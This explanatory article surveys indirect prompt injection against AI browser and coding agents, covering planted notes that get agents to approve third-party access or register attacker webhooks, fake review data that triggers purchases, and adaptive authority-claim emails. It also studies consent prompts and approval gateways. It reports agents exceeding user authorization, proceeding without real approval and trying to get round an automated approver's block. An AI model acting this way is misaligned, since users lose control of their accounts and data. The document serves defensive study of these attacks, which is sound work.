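An agent passes these tests just as the user does, because it opens the service's own page and presses the real button. The form already contains the token, and the browser correctly reports that the request started on the service's site. The strictest cookie setting would make a visitor who follows a link from another site appear signed out at first. Because this is awkward for ordinary users, MDN advises services to use a looser setting for the cookie needed to view a page and the strict setting for the cookie needed to make changes. An agent can then follow a link to a consent page and approve the request there, and the browser will send both cookies with the approval.

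Clickjacking is closer to what happens with an agent, because the attacker uses a real click by the user. The attacker loads the genuine page invisibly on top of a decoy, so a visitor who tries to press a button on the decoy presses one on the hidden page instead. PortSwigger's *Clickjacking (UI redressing)* explains that secret tokens don't prevent this, because the request comes from the genuine page. The usual defense, according to Chrome for Developers' *Mitigate clickjacking with XFO or CSP*, is a header that lets a site control who may embed its pages.

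That header doesn't protect an agent that opens the consent page directly, with nothing laid over it. The attacker doesn't need to disguise the button because he has changed the agent's reason for pressing it.

### Seventy-three approvals

Hossen tested the argument in June 2026 with agents built on the open-source framework Browser Use and two models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The websites ran on his own machine, each under its own host name, so the browser treated them as separate origins. The agents received the pages as text, without screenshots, and their standing instructions didn't mention security.

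In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about a billing export. The attacker had planted a two-sentence note on the page that presented an access request as an unfinished step in the work. The agent followed a link to a consent screen on another origin and approved a third party's access to the user's account, under a permission with "privileged" in its name. It then reported the approval to the user as progress.

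In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in an integration guide. The planted note contained an address on an outside server, and the agent registered it as a webhook, an address to which a service sends an account's events. The outsider would have kept receiving the account's billing events after the agent had finished.

| Page and task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.5 |
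|---|---|---|
| Planted note, user asks for a summary | Approved access in 45 of 45 runs | Approved access in 8 of 8 |
| Planted note, user asks for setup work | Registered the address in 10 of 10 | Registered the address in 10 of 10 |
| Harmless note, same two tasks | Neither action in 74 runs | Neither action in 18 runs |
| Planted note, user asks for a summary, policy stated to the model | Approved access in 7 of 10 | No runs |
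| The same, on pages that labeled the parties | Approved access in 1 of 10 | No runs |
| Task names one account, page asks for another | Submitted the approval in 5 of 5 | Submitted it in 0 of 8 |

Without a defense, the agents completed the action in all 73 attack runs. When a harmless note replaced the planted one, they never attempted it in 92 runs. In 72 of these, which used the summary task, the harmless page also lacked the link to the consent screen, so those runs show only that the agents didn't go looking for something to approve. In the other 20, which used the setup task, the link to the settings page remained and the agents still left the settings alone, so the planted note made the difference in that task.

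The 53 approvals are also stronger evidence than the 20 registrations, because a user who asks for a summary hasn't asked for anything to change. A user who asks an agent to complete all the pending tasks in a guide has more or less told it to do what the guide says, and a human assistant might well have registered the address too. Hossen counts the registration as unauthorized because the user never chose where the billing events would go. That rule is reasonable for such a lasting change, but it also makes a registration unauthorized when the guide is legitimate.

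An agent's click can properly stand in for the user's when the user has asked for that particular approval. In control runs where the task named the application and the account, both models correctly gave the approval. These runs look the same as the attacks if a service receives only the session and the click.

The instruction to the model stated the full policy, which was that only the user's task could authorize an approval and text on web pages could not add to it. With this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved access in 7 of 10 attack runs, and it failed to complete 1 of 10 approvals the user had asked for. With the same instruction, only 1 attack in 10 succeeded on another version of the pages. That version named the parties' roles in its web addresses, marked the planted note as untrusted in the page's code, and used the standard vocabulary of consent screens, which the instruction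 also used.

The labels and wording probably mattered, because chance would produce a gap at least this wide between the two versions only about one time in fifty (Fisher's exact test). The drop from ten successes to seven on the unlabeled pages is much weaker evidence that the instruction helped there, since chance would produce a difference that large about one time in five. Attackers don't label their text as untrusted, so a developer who tests an instruction on labeled pages may think it works far better than it does.

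The last row of the table comes from what Hossen calls a near-miss control. The user asked the agent to approve access to one account, while the page requested access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the page's account every time, but a server check, active in these runs, blocked it. GPT-5.5 never submitted it and told the user that the accounts didn't match. When the user asked only for a summary, though, GPT-5.5 had approved the attacker's request in all eight runs. It seems to have relied on the page unless the user had named an account to check the request against, and a user who wants a summary has no reason to name one.

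Even when the server refused the request, the planted text could still influence what the agent told the user. In 49 of 53 such runs of the consent scenario, the agent's final answer listed approving the access request as a next step for the user. If she followed this advice, the service would receive a click from the account holder herself, prompted by the attacker's text.

The test server made approval easier than some real services would. It had no login and required no further proof at the moment of approval. Many services also rely on the open session at that point, but a passkey prompt or a code from the user's phone would probably have stopped the agent from approving alone. Some companies also require an administrator to approve sensitive permissions. The test server recorded each approval but granted no access.

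The main tests used one planted text per scenario, and most combinations of model and condition had ten runs or fewer. Results varied more outside the main tests. On the labeled pages, without the instruction, OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 approved access in 4 of 10 runs. When the note was less direct and was in small print, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access in 4 of 10 runs and GPT-5.4 in none. The 73 successes in 73 runs therefore show that the attack can work very reliably, but not how often it would work against agents in general.

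### How often models follow planted text

The best evidence that models can resist attacks comes from a test Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those it judges dangerous. The system also scans what the agent reads for planted instructions. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each on the versions available on July 17, 2026. The attackers' aims included stealing data, committing fraud and phishing for passwords.

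None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With auto mode off and no permission prompts, the average success rate was 0.09 percent, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if each model faced the full set. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding agent Codex, 5.83 percent of attacks succeeded with an automated approver (about 42 of 720) and 19.03 percent with full access (about 137 of 720). It did worse when it worked from browser screenshots than when tools returned text.

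Most of the Claude models' resistance thus came from the models themselves, and very little from auto mode. This impressive result counts against any claim that an outsider can steer every agent at will. Zero successes in 720 attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent, or somewhat more because ten runs of the same scenario are not independent.

The test's design matters more than the sampling error. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the published results. Anthropic hadn't seen the scenarios, so it couldn't have trained on them, but nobody had adapted them to the newer models. An attacker who targets Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol can keep rewriting a text until it works on that model, so both models' rates might be higher against attacks made for them.

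Trajectory Labs connected both products to the browser through its own software, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of its automated approver by the time Anthropic published the results in August, and Anthropic notes that the new version could change the results. Both companies have also released newer models since.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition they ran with $40,000 in prizes, in which participants could adapt their attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, planting text in emails, files and web pages across 41 scenarios. In 32 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and kept it out of its final answer to the user. The organizers checked only the action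 in seven scenarios and only the answer in two. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attacks succeeded in 4.8 percent of attempts against agents that called software tools, 3.1 percent against agents that operated a screen, and 2.5 percent against coding agents. At least one attack worked against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

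Participants could see the agent's conversation before they wrote their text and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that most real attackers would lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit on how often a single attempt succeeds. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may well resist better. When the organizers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, 16 percent worked against Gemini 3 Pro and 45 percent against the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

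In the competition, 1.3 percent of attack attempts on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, whereas all 55 of the undefended attack runs on it in Hossen's main tests did. These results are compatible because the competition's rate counts every attempt, including participants' many failed drafts, while Hossen repeated a single text that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models they had first beaten, the attacks worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. A model with a low average rate can therefore still be vulnerable to a few texts that work quite reliably, and one such text may be enough for an attacker who can send it to thousands of people.

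In Hossen's attack, the requested action also looked like part of the job. The Trajectory Labs scenarios had plainly harmful goals, such as stealing credentials, which a model may recognize more easily than one more approval in an office workflow.

### Whether agents could ever be immune

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that no amount of training will completely prevent prompt injection. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of the department has approved it. That claim contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions will not catch it even if it is false. An agent that believes all such claims will pay refunds that were never approved, but ignoring them would mean refusing genuine requests.

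The proof compares two situations in which the agent sees exactly the same evidence. In one, the claim is true and the agent should act, while in the other, an attacker made the claim up. Because the agent can't tell them apart, it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates always add up to one, so training that lowers one must raise the other.

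The proof is sound, but it covers only cases where the agent can't tell the difference. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't establish how common such cases are. If the agent can look up the approval in the company's records, verify a digital signature or ask the user, the two situations no longer look the same. This explains the "may" in their title. It also suggests that developers should make agents more suspicious and also give them reliable ways to check claims.

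The researchers also tested false claims of authority on an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The assistant had permission to read mail but not to send it. Ordinary emails claiming that it had authority to reply got it to send a message in 0.67 percent of cases. After a second model rewrote the emails based on the assistant's responses, mostly by inventing an earlier approval from the user, the attack succeeded in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios. The rewriting model had up to 45 tries per scenario and knew the assistant's standing instructions, but its first attempt worked 61.4 percent of the time. The finished emails also worked without changes in 63.3 percent of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6 percent on Gemini 3 Pro.

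A model that had resisted almost all the fixed emails failed against nearly all the adapted ones, which is a strong reason not to treat the Trajectory Labs result as conclusive. But the harm was small, since sending an unapproved reply is much less harmful than stealing credentials, and the newer Claude models might have resisted the adapted emails too.

Agents sometimes go beyond what the user authorized even without an attacker. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, a colleague's email contained one request the user had authorized, such as creating a ticket, and one she hadn't, such as confirming a commitment to an outside supplier. GPT-5.2 also carried out the unauthorized request in 65 percent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed her approval, the rate fell to 12 percent for GPT-5.2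 and to zero for the other two models. As in the near-miss control with GPT-5.5, a clear statement from the user gave the model something to check the request against.

### Corrupted data

An attacker can also leave the user's request unchanged and alter the information the agent acts on. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted a product review on a shopping page and asked an agent to summarize the reviews. The agent's software had turned the page into a list of texts and buttons, each with a reference number, and the model mistook part of the review for an entry in this list. When it tried to open more of the review, it pressed the purchase button instead, and that one click ordered a product the user had never asked for.

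A model receives three kinds of material: instructions, data that outsiders write, and data that the agent's own software produces, such as reference numbers or the name of an email's sender. In the usual attack, the model treats an outsider's text as an instruction and takes up the attacker's task. In agent data injection, the model treats that text as data from the agent's software and continues the user's task with false information.

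Hardy's customer did something similar. He gave the compiler a file name, and the compiler destroyed the billing records by doing its normal job with that name, though he never told it to destroy them. A model that has learned to ignore every planted instruction could still make the same mistake.

The measurements fit this explanation. Choi and colleagues ran 935 instruction attacks and 108 data attacks on an agent using GPT-5.2 in a simulated office and bank. Without added defenses, 0.2 percent of the instruction attacks and 49.1 percent of the data attacks succeeded. A filter for planted instructions caught 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the data attacks. An automated approver let through 94 of the 108 data attacks because the agent's actions matched the user's request. It referred the other 14 to a human, but gave the right reason for only one. A very strict system that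 tracked where each piece of data came from stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5 percent of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5 percent.

These results limit what one can conclude from the Trajectory Labs test. Anthropic says auto mode's protection is aimed at attacks that force an agent to deviate from the user's instructions, but the agent that placed the order was still trying to summarize the reviews.

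Making a specific request doesn't always protect the user either. In a second demonstration, a developer told a coding agent to apply only a fix recommended by a project's maintainer. The attacker had posted a comment that the model misread as the maintainer's, and the agent ran the attacker's command on the developer's machine. The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. All three asked the developer for approval first, but the explanation beside the request repeated the false claim that the maintainer had recommended the command.

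The review attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an agent called Nanobrowser. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives the items on a page random reference codes that an attacker can't easily guess. Other developers could copy this defense. In laboratory tests, it reduced the attack's success rate to zero on all six models unless the attacker guessed the code. It helps less when the attacker adds a false entry to a list that the agent reads as a whole, such as an extra payment in a bank statement.

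Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports. In July 2026, Choi's *Agent Data Injection* reported that the attack on Claude's browser extension still worked on the latest models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The extension asked the user to confirm before the agent clicked, but the message showed only that the agent was about to click something on the page. A user who had asked for a summary of a product's reviews couldn't tell whether she was agreeing to open the next review or to buy the product.

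## When an agent should ask, and whose answer counts

The agent did at least ask the user who couldn't tell whether she was opening a review or buying a product. Agents take most steps without asking, because an agent that asked before every click would be too tedious to use. So developers have to decide which steps the user's request already covers, and what counts as an answer when the agent does ask.

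### Three kinds of consent

A user can consent to a task by asking for a result and leaving the steps to the agent. She can consent to one action, such as a payment, after seeing its details. She can also give a standing permission, usually with a button marked "always allow", which covers every later action of that kind until she withdraws it.

In Hossen's tests, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks, and it registered an outsider's address for the billing events. She had consented to a task, which reasonably covered opening the guide, following its links and changing routine settings such as the time zone. Her consent may even have covered registering an address, but not this one, which she had never seen. To consent to that action, she would have needed a prompt showing the address and what the service would send there. If, weeks earlier, she had been working through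 a different guide and had given the agent standing permission to change such settings, it could have registered the address without any prompt.

An agent can decide whether to ask by checking who supplied the important detail, such as the recipient. If the user named the recipient, or the agent took it from a record she controls, her request covers it. If it came from a page that strangers can edit, and the action sends data out or has a lasting effect, the agent should ask. This test is imperfect because genuine guides supply addresses too, and a user who doesn't know the right one may approve whatever she sees. A company can spare her the question by keeping a list of the addresses it accepts.

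In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online identity, South (2025) describes a button click or menu choice as "a clear, auditable grant of intent" and contrasts it with an open-ended request. When a user forwards a long email thread with a short instruction, for example, the agent has to work out how much authority she has delegated. South also expects users to face thousands of permission requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. Standing permissions reduce the number of requests but conflict with least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its current job needs.

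In practice, products blur the three kinds of consent. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the request was labeled as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence, but the log supports the conclusion that the product accepted consent to the task even though the user had chosen to approve each action. A draft does little harm, but the same inference would matter more if the agent sent the message.

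Standing permissions can also be hard to withdraw. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the history and kept it. Academic proposals do worse. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. Two others learn a policy from the user's individual decisions and give her no way to undo what they learned, so consent to one action can become a standing permission without her knowledge.

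### Who decides when to ask

The simplest arrangement is to train the model to ask. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that works in a remote browser, to request confirmation before actions with outside effects, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked before 91.0 percent of relevant actions. Among critical actions, it asked before 100 percent of financial transactions and changes to document permissions, and before 99.9 percent of high-stakes messages. OpenAI considers the 91.0 percent figure an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test.

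OpenAI reported these figures when discussing the risk of agent mistakes, such as buying the wrong product. It also lists confirmations among its defenses against prompt injection and refers readers to the same figures, but its description of the tests doesn't mention planted text. In separate tests of attacks that tried to make the agent fetch sensitive data and send it out, the model resisted in 67 percent of cases without the product's other filters. Perfect recall on ordinary payments therefore doesn't show that an agent steered by planted text would ask before paying, because the text influences the same model that decides whether to ask.

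ChatGPT agent also had a Watch Mode for sensitive sites, such as an email or bank account where the user had signed in. Once the agent reached such a site, it would pause whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation, and this applied for the rest of the task. If the agent keeps running, that is evidence that the user is at the computer, which an ordinary session doesn't provide. It is weaker evidence that the user is following what the agent does, and the user still has to recognize a bad step and stop it in time.

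OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. OpenAI counted how often the agent caused an unintended outcome, with and without a written policy telling it when to get the user's approval. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy reduced the overall rate from 18.8 to 8.0 percent and the rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. For GPT-6 Astra, the overall rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent, and the rate of unauthorized transactions from 6.8 to 4.3 percent.

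Asking thus helped the weaker model a great deal, while the stronger one avoided most of the trouble without the policy. Data leaks are the exception. GPT-6 Astra leaked data in 4.3 percent of cases without the policy and 4.5 percent with it. That difference could easily be chance, so there is no sign that the policy helped. These results cover mistakes under difficult conditions and can't be compared with the 2025 recall figures, because an agent can avoid a bad outcome without asking anyone. OpenAI says in its announcement that the model fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. That approach is sensible, but it relies on the model to judge which gaps are routine.

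A developer can take that judgment away from the model with fixed rules, ordinary code that stops the agent before every action on a list. Planted text can't make this code skip a confirmation. The 1Password extension's prompt before it fills in a credit card works this way. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, Michael and Roesner had to approve every action that the permission settings covered, and they found no way to turn this off. But in agent mode, the agent opened Gmail in a remote browser without asking, because the settings covered the official connection to Gmail but not the website. Training the model to ask before purchases and emails might not have helped either, because opening a mailbox changes nothing, though it may be all a thief needs.

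Fixed rules also produce many questions, so some products leave the decision to an automated approver, such as Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex. In Michael and Roesner's tests, Auto-review was off by default, and users could disable it at any time but couldn't choose which tools it applied to. An automated approver reads every request and isn't affected by fatigue, but it can make the same factual mistakes as the agent, as it did in Choi and colleagues' tests with corrupted data. The agent also has to accept a refusal. In OpenAI's tests that began just after Auto-review had blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

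### When a question is worth the interruption

Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *d* the chance that the reviewer notices, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. Without a question, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the reviewer stops a share *d* of the wrong actions, which leaves *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, and she spends *c* every time. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

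*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an interruption takes 30 seconds of a person's time at $30 an hour, so *c* is 25 cents. The other figures in this table are also invented, to show how the rule works.

| Action | Chance it is wrong | Chance she notices | Loss | Expected saving | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save an email draft | 1 in 50 | 50% | $1 | $0.01 | No |
| Pay an invoice | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | $2,000 | $1.00 | Yes |
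| Send billing events to a new address, shown in full | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | $10,000 | $5.00 | Yes |
| The same, but the prompt mentions only a click | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $0.10 | No |

The last row doesn't mean that the agent should go ahead. The expected loss is still $10, and the vague prompt would remove only ten cents of it. The developer should improve the prompt, check the address in some other way or block the action.

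An agent should consider what it has just read when it estimates the chance that an action is wrong. If the bank details on the invoice came from an email that arrived this morning, the chance of fraud might be 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the expected saving from asking rises from $1 to $50. A rule based only on the type of action would not account for this difference.

The right-hand side should also include two other drawbacks of asking. Reviewers sometimes refuse acceptable actions, so the user loses the benefit or has to repeat the work. Each question may also make people less attentive to the next, and measured detection rates are often already low, so a prompt that is worthwhile by itself can do more harm than good when added to others.

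*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, presents a more detailed model for long tasks. The model assumes that each step has some probability of being correct and that one wrong step makes all later steps wrong. At a checkpoint, the user checks whether the work so far is correct. If it isn't, she looks through the steps since the last point she verified until she finds the first error and corrects it, and the agent redoes the rest. If every step succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that the first error comes at the *m*th step after the last verified point is *q*^(*m* − 1) × (1 − *q*). The model weights the time needed to recover from each possible error by its probability and adds the confirmation time. An algorithm then works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimize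 the total expected time.

The researchers tested the schedule with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. For an eight-step shopping task, they assumed the agent would get each step right 87.5 percent of the time, which gives it a 34 percent chance of finishing without an error. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks reduced the average time by 13.54 percent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The scheduled checks saved about 29 percent of the time when the error came early, but made the task 4.5 percent slower when it came late.

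This is good evidence that intermediate checks can save time with an unreliable agent. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because the model includes no loss except time and assumes that the user's check settles whether the work is correct, so *d* in the simple rule is always 1. The researchers' preliminary study casts doubt on that assumption. Participants missed an existing error in five of its 40 trials, even though nobody was trying to deceive them.

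A time-based schedule would also leave out some of the most valuable questions. As agents become more accurate, the schedule includes fewer checks, until it may be quickest to check only at the end. A final check is fine for a spreadsheet, which the agent can redo, but too late for an email that has already been sent. An attack may be very rare but cause a very large loss, which the simple rule counts and the time-based model doesn't. Zhou and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest that future work include losses besides time and study mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

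### Whose answer counts

An approval protects the user only if she gave it. The agent or the service must therefore receive her answer through a channel that neither the agent nor a stranger can write to. An ordinary web page isn't such a channel when an agent controls the browser, because the agent can press the approval button itself. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's extension for Chrome accepted clicks without checking that they came from a person. Developers can fix this flaw by rejecting clicks generated by scripts.

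South proposes to resolve the confusion between agent and user through delegation, in which the agent identifies itself and proves that the user has authorized it to act for her within certain limits. The service could then refuse to accept the agent's click as her consent and ask her separately, for example on her phone. This is harder with agents that operate an ordinary browser because, as South notes, they bypass the controls that services have built for other software.

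The agent must also distinguish the user's answer from other messages that arrive while it waits. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, and OpenAI includes the results in its system card. Astra often tried to get the user's permission for certain actions (81 percent), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 percent). In some of these cases, it had correctly identified the messages as automated in its written reasoning. The exercises were unusual and the model often considered that they might be simulated, so the rates don't transfer to office work, but the results show that an agent can ask for permission and then proceed without it. Software that blocks the action until the user approves would prevent this, because it wouldn't depend on how the model interprets the reply.

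Asking can also give an attacker an opening. In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) took tasks from an existing test environment with simulated office, chat, travel and bank accounts. They removed from each request one detail that only the user could supply, such as the recipient of a message, so that the agent had to ask for it. They built 728 combinations of task and attack, and placed the same attacker's goal either in the reply to the agent's question or in data that the agent read when given the task with the detail left in. The reply also contained the missing detail, so the agent couldn't just ignore the reply.

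With Gemini 3 Flash, 2.2 percent of attacks succeeded through ordinary data and 35.7 percent through the reply. The rates for OpenAI's o3 were 1.8 and 34.0 percent, while both rates for Claude Opus 4.7 were near zero. A guard that removed suspicious passages reduced Gemini 3 Flash's 35.7 percent rate to 27.0 percent, and a filter that restricted the agent's tools after the reply reduced it to 23.9 percent. Neither could block every attack, because the agent needed part of the reply and some of the tools to do its job.

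The comparison changes both whether the agent is waiting for an answer and whether the attacker's text arrives as that answer. The researchers also ran a version in which the agent had asked its question but the planted text still came through ordinary data. This raised the attack success rate for the two Gemini models by only 2.3 to 5.0 percentage points, and lowered it for some other models. Most of the increase for Gemini 3 Flash therefore came from the reply channel. Pausing to ask is fairly safe if only the user can write the reply, but dangerous if the reply comes through a shared document, an email thread or another program that a stranger can influence.

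The setup probably understates the danger because each task lacked only one detail and the attackers didn't adapt their text to the agent's questions. But it also assumes that the attacker can insert text into the reply, which would be difficult in many products. A simple precaution for approvals is to use a yes-or-no button in the agent's own interface, since a free-text reply can contain an attacker's instruction. Agents still need free text when they ask for a name or a date, but the software can limit the answer to the expected type, so that a request for a date accepts only a date.

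### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Even a genuine answer from an attentive user can be wrong if the prompt shows only the next step. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report file. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file has an ordinary name. Nothing in the request shows that the report contains the data she wanted to withhold.

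The researchers propose an approval screen that describes the consequence of the action. It quotes the user's original restriction, names the file and the recipient, and states in one place that the attachment contains material from the raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind this statement, but has to judge for herself whether the action breaks her rule.

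A software monitor outside the agent produces the statement, because the agent might repeat what the attacker wants the user to believe. The monitor records each action and tracks where every file came from. When the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it, even if only part of that material was included. Before an important action, the monitor compares the combined effect with the user's restriction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. It returns "unknown" when the record is incomplete, so that missing evidence isn't treated as a sign that the action is safe.

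To test the screen, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on harmful requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
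| Details, the user's restriction and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The screens in the last two rows contained the same information, so comparing them isolates the effect of how it was arranged. After statistical adjustment, the consequence screen reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 percent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The proposal is promising, but the study is too small to establish that the arrangement helps. Half of the requests were harmful, far more than a user would normally see, so people may be less likely to notice harmful requests in everyday use.

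The simple rule gives an idea of when the consequence screen is worth the extra time. At $30 an hour, the short description costs about 14 cents per decision and catches 45 percent of harmful requests, while the consequence screen costs about 28 cents and catches 76 percent. If these rates held in practice, the consequence screen would be the better choice whenever the expected loss, *p* × *L*, exceeded about 46 cents. But it also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, 17 out of 120 instead of 10. If each wrong refusal costs $5, the threshold rises to about $1.40. The $2,000 invoice in the earlier table has an expected loss of $2, so it would still justify the consequence screen, but the email draft would not justify either screen.

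The consequence screen had no advantage over the log when a violation depended on several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. The screen also depends on the monitor, and participants could assume that the monitor's statements were correct. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. When the monitor misses a violation, the user may see a screen that gives her no reason to refuse.

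## Tying an approval to the exact action

An accurate approval screen does little good if the agent can press the button itself, or if the action can change between the user's answer and when it runs. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives a test that covers both failures. Under this test, an approval protects an action only if someone who controls the agent cannot produce the approval and the approval is tied to the exact action that then runs.

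They assume that the attacker chooses every action the agent requests and every word it shows the user, and that he can read or change anything the agent can reach, including its memory, its chat window and the computer it runs on. In most of the attacks described so far, planted text only diverted an agent that was otherwise doing the user's job. But a safeguard that holds under this assumption doesn't depend on how well the model resists planted text, which is useful because measured resistance varies so much.

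Many ordinary approvals fail the test. If the agent posts "reply yes to continue" in a chat, anyone who can write there can answer. A one-time code sent to the user's phone is harder to obtain, but once the user enters it, the agent can use it to approve a different action. An approval for a whole session has the same weakness.

### Where the two conditions come from

The first condition comes from multi-factor authentication. EU payment rules require "two or more independent factors" for online payments and account access, according to the law firm Ganado's *EBA Q&A clarifies strong customer authentication requirements in open banking solutions*. Kodathala and colleagues stress the word "independent". Whether factors are independent depends on where each one is kept and who can operate it. If a customer types her password and one-time code into the same fake page, the two count as one factor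 against the person who runs that page.

By this standard, even a passkey on the agent's own computer isn't independent, because the attacker is assumed to control the whole computer. That assumption is stricter than many real cases require, since an agent confined to a browser can't touch a fingerprint sensor.

The second condition comes from a rule called dynamic linking, in the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389. When a customer approves a remote payment, she must see the amount and the payee, and the code that authenticates the payment must be linked to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. If she approves €80 to her plumber, nobody can use that approval to send €800, or to send €80 to someone else.

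Kodathala and colleagues extend dynamic linking from payments to everything an agent does. Effect binding means tying an approval to the complete details of one action, so that it cannot be used for another. For an email, these details include the recipients, subject, text and any attachments, and a change to any of them can turn a harmless message into a leak.

### What the user sees and what her device signs

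Effect binding gives little protection if the user approved the wrong details. Cryptographers use the principle "what you see is what you sign", which means the device should show the signer exactly what her signature covers. This is easy on paper because the text and the signature are on the same sheet. On a computer, one program may display the text while another signs the data, and the principle fails if the display program belongs to someone who gains from a mismatch.

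Passkeys have this gap because the user's device doesn't display the challenge it signs. The challenge is normally a random value, so seeing it would tell her nothing.

A service can put a code derived from a particular payment into the challenge that the user's device signs, so that the signature covers that payment. But the user still has to rely on the web page to show her which payment she is approving. A dishonest page could show her one payment and send her device the challenge for another, and her signature on the second would be valid.

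The usual remedy is a trusted path, meaning a display that the attacker's software can't alter. Agents make this harder because they often control the chat window or terminal that shows the confirmation prompt.

### How the reference design works

Kodathala and colleagues built Agent Step-Up (ASU), named after the extra check, or step-up, that a service requires only for risky actions. Its main part is a gateway, a program on a separate computer that holds the credentials for actions such as sending mail and making payments. The agent has none of these credentials, so it must send the gateway a call that names a tool and gives the details, such as an email's recipient and text. The user has already registered a passkey on her phone, using a one-time token that the agent could not access.

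1. The agent sends the gateway a call and may add an explanation of what it is doing.
2. The gateway rewrites the call in a canonical form, a standard layout in which the same action always produces the same text. It puts email addresses in lower case, for instance, and writes file locations out in full. It rejects details that the tool doesn't define, and it leaves out the agent's explanation.
3. The gateway computes a hash of this text, a short value that changes if anyone alters a single character. The design assumes that nobody can find two texts with the same hash.
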